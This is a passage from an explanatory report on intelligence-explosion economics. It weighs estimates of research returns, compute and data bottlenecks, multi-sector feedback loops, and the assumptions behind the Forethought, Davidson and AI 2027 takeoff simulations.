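Neither measure captures research from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and draw heavily on work in computer vision. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assembled the American productivity data, left the falling price of light out of their study because of the same problem. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and the economists couldn't work out whose research to count. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs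 have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If so, total research effort has grown more slowly than the company's, and the true r is higher than estimated.

The growth of compute probably biases estimates of r upwards. Chips and software improved together, so some gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on having more chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a lower r when compute is fixed or grows slowly. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools, and including them could raise r.

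The estimates of r also use training efficiency for A, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Better training produces more capable AI researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary ones a more capable one is worth. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, the feedback is stronger than the estimates suggest. But Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so treating intelligence itself as the output would lower r.

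They also doubt that the equation works so far outside its usual range. Economists developed it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. If experiments need more chips as well as more labour, their simplest correction cuts every estimate of r by two-thirds, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

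These estimates are fragile, but they still count against treating a fizzle as the default. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work out what would happen if these estimates held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. The calculation starts from an estimate that training efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, and rounds up to nine doublings:

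4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the figure below 2. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still sound. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, λ − β falls to 0.17. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up then takes about three years and requires efficiency to rise about a millionfold instead of about 370-fold. Progress is then much more likely to reach a ceiling on efficiency first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses Monte Carlo simulation to account for such uncertainty.

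### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, with people still doing part of the work. Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

(return to research effort) × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The product of the three terms measures how large a further efficiency gain an initial gain produces. A 1% rise in efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort raises efficiency again. If that further rise is more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. The return to research effort, r, is the familiar ratio of growth rates, with both staff and compute counted as effort. If AI were the only input and its labour grew in proportion to efficiency, the other two terms would multiply to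 1 and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research effort at 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so tripling compute adds about 7 points. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute, so each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency also adds about 6.5 points.

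Raising the index by one point therefore requires about 15% more efficiency (1/6.5), which takes about 15% more research effort if the return is 1. The loop sustains itself if each extra point of capability adds at least that much research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

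To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point, well below 15%.

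The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain gives about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research effort rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate then exceeds the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. The table shows the product of the three elasticities for each combination. These recalculations are arithmetic on the published inputs and are not findings by Cunningham and colleagues.

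| Productivity gain over 16 points | Extra effort per point | Product if efficiency grows 3-fold a year (threshold 15%) | Product if efficiency grows 10-fold a year (threshold 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable pair of figures gives a result above 1, and there are reasons to doubt that pair. If the effect is 6.5, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year to the index from software alone. Claude gained only 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a span that Cunningham and colleagues loosely describe as the last two years of progress. Growth in training compute should account for part of that gain. Either efficiency has grown more slowly than tenfold a year, or a gain in efficiency adds less to the index than they assume.

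A fourfold gain for engineers also raises research effort less than fourfold, because effort includes compute. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has an elasticity of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point, which is below both thresholds.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If effort doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would have added about 17% each, enough to pass even the higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

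A second method estimates the same elasticity without surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers by γ, which compares the value of better AI researchers with the value of more of them. Older data imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth roughly as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on inference to reach the 15% threshold, or a quarter to reach 7%. If γ is 0.15, spending the whole budget on inference would still fall just short of the 15% threshold. No developer publishes its inference share, and the estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

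The calibration also assumes that AI effort affects efficiency in the same way as human effort. An experiment by METR suggests that it doesn't yet. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If that holds for AI research generally, spending more on inference adds less than its share of the budget suggests.

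Developers could settle much of this by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference, and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

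## Compute, data and tasks that resist automation

An r above 1 predicts lasting acceleration only if no other input runs short. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Those AI researchers would produce ideas much faster than people do, but they would have no additional chips for testing them.

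How much the shortage matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which combines research compute K and labour L into research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the power law K^γ L^(1−γ). With a fixed stock of chips, adding labour can raise effort without limit if σ is at least 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

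For example, take equal weights and σ = 0.5, and measure both inputs relative to their starting levels. The function simplifies to F = 2KL/(K + L). If compute stays at 1, ten times the labour raises effort to 1.82, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited AI labour can't more than double it. But the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.9, it is 512 times the starting level, which leaves room for a large speed-up before progress stalls.

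Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an intelligence explosion when the stock of chips is fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows however large r is. The only exception is a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human workforce could then produce an explosion without AI.

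### Two readings of the same spending

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. Their σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and are drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

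The first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible if r is above 1. The second version replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

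Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more compute per employee. In the first version, they did so because compute had become relatively cheap. In the second, they did so because frontier models had grown and useful experiments had to grow with them, which made the price of an experiment rise faster than wages. The two versions therefore differ on whether useful experiments must grow as fast as frontier training runs.

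Chan and colleagues see evidence both that small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale and that researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones. If results carry over from experiments at a thousandth of the frontier size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this multiplier constant. AI researchers who kept finding ways to learn from smaller experiments would ease the compute bottleneck even if σ were zero.

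The data are too weak to answer the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

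The choice of version still strongly affects a forecast. The table uses the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r = 1.5, and weights compute and labour equally. It shows the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, as a multiple of its value at full automation. The calculations are illustrative and do not come from Whitfill and Wu.

| Role of compute | After A rises 10-fold | After A rises 100-fold |
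|---|---|---|
| Research needs no compute for experiments | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| σ = 2.58 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| σ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Even when σ is 2.58, growth slows by about 5% before it speeds up, because labour at first contributes only half of research effort. When σ is 1 or below, progress slows from the start, even though r is 1.5.

A modeller who can't choose between the versions can give each a weight. Suppose r has an 80% chance of exceeding 1 and each version is equally likely to be right. If the second version rules out an explosion, the probability of an explosion falls from 80% under the first version alone to 40%.

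### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

A fixed stock of chips could also make better algorithms less useful. Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations by removing features from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features made less than a twofold difference. The full set, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

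Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as compute grows. However, this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

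Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for an explosion. Researchers usually assume that capability C is efficiency times training compute, C = A·T, so that better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T)·T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 25 to 100 increases capability from 2,500 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the developer gets more compute, so capability would stay at T² even if AI researchers kept discovering better algorithms at an accelerating rate.

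Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, and Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look instead for ones that work well in small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

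If progress keeps depending on scale, a software intelligence explosion is more likely to die out. Gundlach and colleagues add that such progress has helped developers with more compute more than it has helped smaller ones. A rival with fewer chips therefore gains less from copying the leader's algorithms. This makes a contest among a few large developers more likely than one among many.

### Tasks that only people can do

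The models described so far assume that AI can do all the labour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) modelled an economy that automates its tasks gradually. If the tasks complement each other, the ones that machines can't do hold back the whole economy, however cheap the rest become. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this model to AI research. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and let σ now measure how easily one task substitutes for another. With unlimited AI labour, the most research that can get done is

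(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone. If σ is 0.5, this ceiling is 4 when AI can do half of the tasks, 100 when it can do 90% and 10,000 when it can do 99%. The ceiling rises partly because people can move to the tasks that remain. At 90%, ten times as many of them work on each of these tasks as before.

A high ceiling on research effort matters only if there is enough AI labour to approach it. With 90% of tasks automated, research effort rises about 11-fold if AI labour is worth ten times the human workforce, and about 55-fold if it is worth a hundred times. When AI labour is scarce, automating more tasks mostly divides the same chips among more tasks.

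An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires two kinds of progress. Efficiency has to improve, so that fixed chips supply more AI labour, and AI has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling. Each has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, the AI labour that each chip supplies rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Some tasks always need people, but progress still keeps accelerating if, and only if, η and μ both exceed 1.

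Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The capability estimate depends on how fast METR's time horizon is growing and on an assumption about how research tasks vary in length. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Monte Carlo draws. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

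The 49% is one of the few published probabilities of an explosion that come directly from a growth model, but Tadepalli's model generously assumes that compute for experiments and training never runs short and that the elasticities stay the same as technology advances. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, the true probability is far lower.

Uneven automation could also produce a short-lived acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose computing needs have two parts, only one of which AI can help reduce. If the parts start out equal, eliminating that one doubles overall efficiency, and AI can then improve it no further. Similarly, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where it can easily check whether a change worked, as in making trained models run faster, and least in designing new architectures.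 A year of rapid gains might therefore come from a component that is about to reach its limit.

Tasks that resist automation make a gradual takeoff more likely than a sudden one, unless AI quickly learns to do them. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow progress.

### Training time, data and narrow acceleration

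A large training run can take three months or more. If an explosion means three years of progress in six months, at most two such runs can happen in sequence during it, and each new model would have to improve on the last by about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Long training runs therefore limit how fast progress can accelerate, but they don't necessarily prevent it from accelerating.

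Developers can get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining or by making training more efficient. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, they could repeat a 90-day run in nine days. But a developer that wants the most capable model may keep the run at 90 days and use the gain to make the model better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the length of training runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

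Data may run short sooner. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced the need for human data by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Genewein and colleagues think self-generated data, from simulations and the real world, might overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

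This method works best where results are quick and easy to check. An AI researcher can change a training program and find out within hours whether it runs faster, whereas a biologist may wait months for the result of an experiment. AI could therefore become much better at improving AI while other abilities lag behind.

Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve algorithms narrow capabilities, and those that matter for the wider economy broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the loop must be strong enough to make up for any weakening of the link between better algorithms and broad capabilities:

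(strength of the loop) + (change in the link) > 1

The strength of the loop is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt. The change in the link is the percentage by which broad capabilities become more or less responsive to A when A rises by 1%. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, and broad capabilities become 0.3% less responsive with each 1% rise in A. The two add up to 0.9, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates but broad capabilities don't.

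The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) has a related model of how much AI speeds up research in fields from cancer treatment to software design. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. These can differ greatly between medicine and software.

Shortages of data outside programming and mathematics make a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one. Chan and colleagues note that a narrow acceleration could give society more time to respond. It could still be dangerous if it included hacking. Narrow progress could also become broad if AI researchers discovered, for example, how to train models on far less data.

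### Several loops at once

The shortages considered so far all weaken a single loop, in which better AI software produces better AI software. AI could also help to design chips, and better chips would speed up research on both chips and software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that speed each other up. As with Burtsev's two laboratories, sectors can sustain acceleration together even if none could alone.

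Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips, with these invented elasticities:

| | Effect on the rate of software progress | Effect on the rate of chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves by 1% | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Chips improve by 1% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

Software alone would fizzle, because a 1% improvement raises its rate of progress by only 0.6%. Chips alone would fizzle too. If software improves by 1% and chips improve by 0.905%, however, the rate of software progress rises by 0.6% + 0.45% = 1.05%, and the rate of chip progress rises by 0.5% + 0.45% = 0.95%. Each rise is about 1.05 times the improvement in that sector, so both sectors accelerate.

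The number 1.05 is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which Davidson and colleagues call the feedback matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a mix of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. The acceleration sustains itself if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, and growth eventually slows if it is below 1.

When two sectors would each fizzle alone, a simpler check is whether the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from the threshold. Software falls 0.4 short and chips fall 0.5 short, which gives a product of 0.20. The cross-effects are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25 and the sectors accelerate together. If both cross-effects were 0.4, their product would be only 0.16 and both sectors would fizzle.

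Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years, which shows how much a little automation outside software can add. Bottlenecks don't reverse this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen within one company as well as across the economy. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although most of the money they spend comes from investors. A strong enough revenue loop can accelerate capability even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

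A developer can use better software almost at once, but adding chips requires factories, data centres and power stations that take years to build. Local opposition can delay construction further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Investment also cannot outgrow the economy for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If a country spent 1% of its output on AI chips and increased that spending at the same rate while output stayed constant, chips would take up 98% of output after five years. Before then, either AI must make the economy grow much faster or investment in chips must grow more slowly.

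Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) simulates this process for a whole economy. It combines a model of how compute improves AI, a model of which tasks AI can then automate, and a growth model in which people choose how much to invest. Adjustment costs make very rapid investment expensive. Users choose the assumptions and GATE calculates the resulting path, so it gives probabilities only if users first assign probabilities to the assumptions.

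Revenue from AI can fund more chips, which in turn improve AI. This loop makes an acceleration over several years more likely, even if software improvements alone can't sustain one. Rivals would have time to see the factories and data centres being built, although the richest company or country could still outbid them for chips.

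## Simulations of how fast a takeoff would be

A Monte Carlo simulation can turn a growth equation into probabilities for different takeoff speeds once each uncertain parameter has a range. In some cases, a reader can work out most of the result from the ranges alone.

### Davidson's model of 2023

The researcher Tom Davidson built an early simulation of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. It starts before full automation and covers hardware as well as software. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how it works. (AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario.)

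Davidson divided AI research into many tasks. Using the human brain as a guide, he estimated how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) AI would need to do all of them. He also estimated how much less it would need to do 20% of them. The simulation then repeats a loop. The share of tasks AI can do, together with the compute for experiments and for running AI, determines how much research gets done. The standard growth equation calculates how much that research improves software, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the tasks.

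Takeoff speed depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing that gap takes four years. If automation raises the growth rate to a hundredfold a year, it takes two.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, which takes a similar approach, predicts 2034 with its median settings. Both models continue past full automation, but AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim to model that period well.

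### Years of progress in a single year

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden published a smaller model through Forethought that focuses on the period after full automation. It begins when a developer deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses for safety or legal checks.

The model has four inputs:

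| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Effect of parallel labour on the pace of progress, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution, so every value in the range is equally likely. The other three are log-uniform, so every doubling is equally likely. For example, an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 has the same 25% probability as one between 16 and 32.

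Forethought's r is already reduced to account for the chips that experiments need, so progress accelerates if r is above 1, even with fixed compute. This adjustment works only because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1 rather than lower.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, measured by how many extra AI workers an improvement is worth. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. Each later doubling takes

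2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. With the median values, that is about 3% less time. If r is 2.4, each doubling takes 11% less time, and if r is 0.6, it takes 15% more.

The model also lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so r reaches zero at the ceiling. An r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, which is less than two orders of magnitude if the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away. With median inputs, progress therefore speeds up slightly and then slows down. An r that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72% of the way.

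Forethought reports the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and compute. It assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. The simulation gives a 57% probability of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18% probability of at least ten. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress within four months are 41% and 12%.

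All the ranges rely on judgement. Most of Forethought's estimates of the initial speed-up were between 10-fold and 28-fold. One estimate, about 15-fold, comes from a simple formula in which having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold and having them think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold. Forethought chose a lower median, 8-fold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

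The ceiling is even less certain. Forethought guesses that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10²⁸ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, it puts this gap at two to six orders of magnitude. It then adds four to ten more for ways in which AI could learn better than people do, such as by using more relevant data. These gains added up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, but it cut the figure to 10 in case it had counted some of them twice. The largest recorded gain in training efficiency it found was about two orders of magnitude over three years.

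### How much of the answer is in the ranges

Forethought also concludes that progress will probably (about 60%) keep accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. No simulation is necessary to reach this number. Progress accelerates if r starts above 1, and for a log-uniform range from 0.4 to 3.6 the probability of that is

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = ln(3.6) / ln(9) = 1.28 / 2.20 ≈ 58%

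If the range started at 0.2, the denominator would be ln(18), or 2.89, and the probability would fall to 44%. If Forethought had kept its range but made every value equally likely, rather than every doubling, the probability would be 81%. The headline figure of 60% therefore largely reflects the chosen range.

The centre of the range is also sensitive to Forethought's assumptions. Forethought started from an r of 1.4, which Epoch AI had estimated for computer vision, and made five adjustments to reach 1.2. One adjustment doubles r because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. Experiments on small models suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought gave the experiments more weight and settled on 2. With a factor of 1.7, the median r would be about 1.02. If the range still ran from a third of the median to three times the median,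 the probability of acceleration would be 51%.

The initial speed-up can be checked in the same way. If software progress stayed at its initial speed until it reached the ceiling, with no feedback, three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6. The probability of drawing one that large is ln(32/6)/ln(16), or 60%. The table compares calculations like this one, which are not Forethought's, with the results of Forethought's simulation.

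| Outcome | Initial speed-up alone | Forethought's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in one year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years of progress in one year | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years of progress in four months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years of progress in four months | 0% | 12% |

For the mildest outcome, feedback makes almost no difference because the runs it slows down roughly cancel out those it speeds up. Someone who doubts the 57% should therefore look first at the initial speed-up. If its range were 2 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the 60% in the table would fall to 47%. Feedback, r and the ceiling matter much more for the extreme outcomes. In 40% of runs, ten years of progress is impossible because the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away.

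One of Forethought's more reassuring conclusions is that a year of the explosion won't contain 30 years of progress unless there is a major change in how AI works. The simulation could not have produced any other result, because the ceiling limits every run to at most 16 years of progress in total.

Forethought tried two variations. In one, developers have to retrain their models from scratch and use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. This changed the results by at most two percentage points. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But because this simulation starts earlier, Forethought raised the range of r to between 0.57 and 5.1 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The new range raises the probability that r starts above 1 from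 58% to 74%, by the same log-uniform formula. Forethought attributes the larger explosion to these more aggressive inputs.

Forethought's simulation draws r and p independently, although both depend on the returns to research labour. One objection is that a high p with an unchanged r then implies that ideas also get harder to find more quickly. Forethought replies that the best evidence is about r, which is a ratio, so a higher guess for one part of it should raise the guess for the other. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't make the evidence for r any stronger. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Even that may be too precise, since changing the lower bound of one range moves an estimate from 60% to 40%.

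### The milestones of AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips, and then estimates how much faster AI would make that work.

The simulated takeoff has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research as well as the best engineer but 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for each of the company's researchers. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. Superintelligence meets a similar standard on every cognitive task.

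| Step | Time for humans alone (80% range) | AI speed-up, start to end of step | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

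The second step involves 19 years of human work, which would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed-up grows during the step, the simulated time falls in between, at a little under four months. The median for the whole takeoff, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, is about a year, with an 80% range of three months to more than 70 years.

The figure of 19 years depends heavily on a single guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that 10 years of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that 5 more would produce one as good as its best. Those 5 years multiply total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19. If matching the best researcher took 10 extra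 years, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19. Their 80% range for the extra years is 1 to 25.

They also had to choose between conflicting estimates of the speed-up. When they listed the ways superhuman AI researchers could save time and multiplied the effects, they got a speed-up of 417. This felt too high to them, so they used 25, close to the results of two methods that drew on surveys. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

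### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the years before and after full automation together. The new model includes growth in compute and divides research skill into coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The takeoff now starts with an automated coder, which can replace a company's human coders but doesn't have to outperform 30 sped-up copies of each one.

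In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why taste, the skill of choosing experiments well, matters so much in the model. He recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. An AI that chooses experiments five times as well would get five times as much useful research from the same chips.

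Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to raise research effort by M orders of magnitude. The next tenfold gain requires total research to rise by β orders of magnitude. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β, so M/β is the equivalent of r.

The December model's median values are 0.248 for M and 0.315 for β, a ratio of 0.79. At that ratio, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last if taste is the only thing improving. But the inputs are uncertain, and doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the old forecast, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

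With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gives a 26% probability that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder, and 43% that it arrives within three years. Lifland then used his judgement to adjust these figures to 30% and 60%. He made the larger adjustment mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. That is a sensible reason, but the 60% is a forecaster's opinion, 17 points above the simulation's result.

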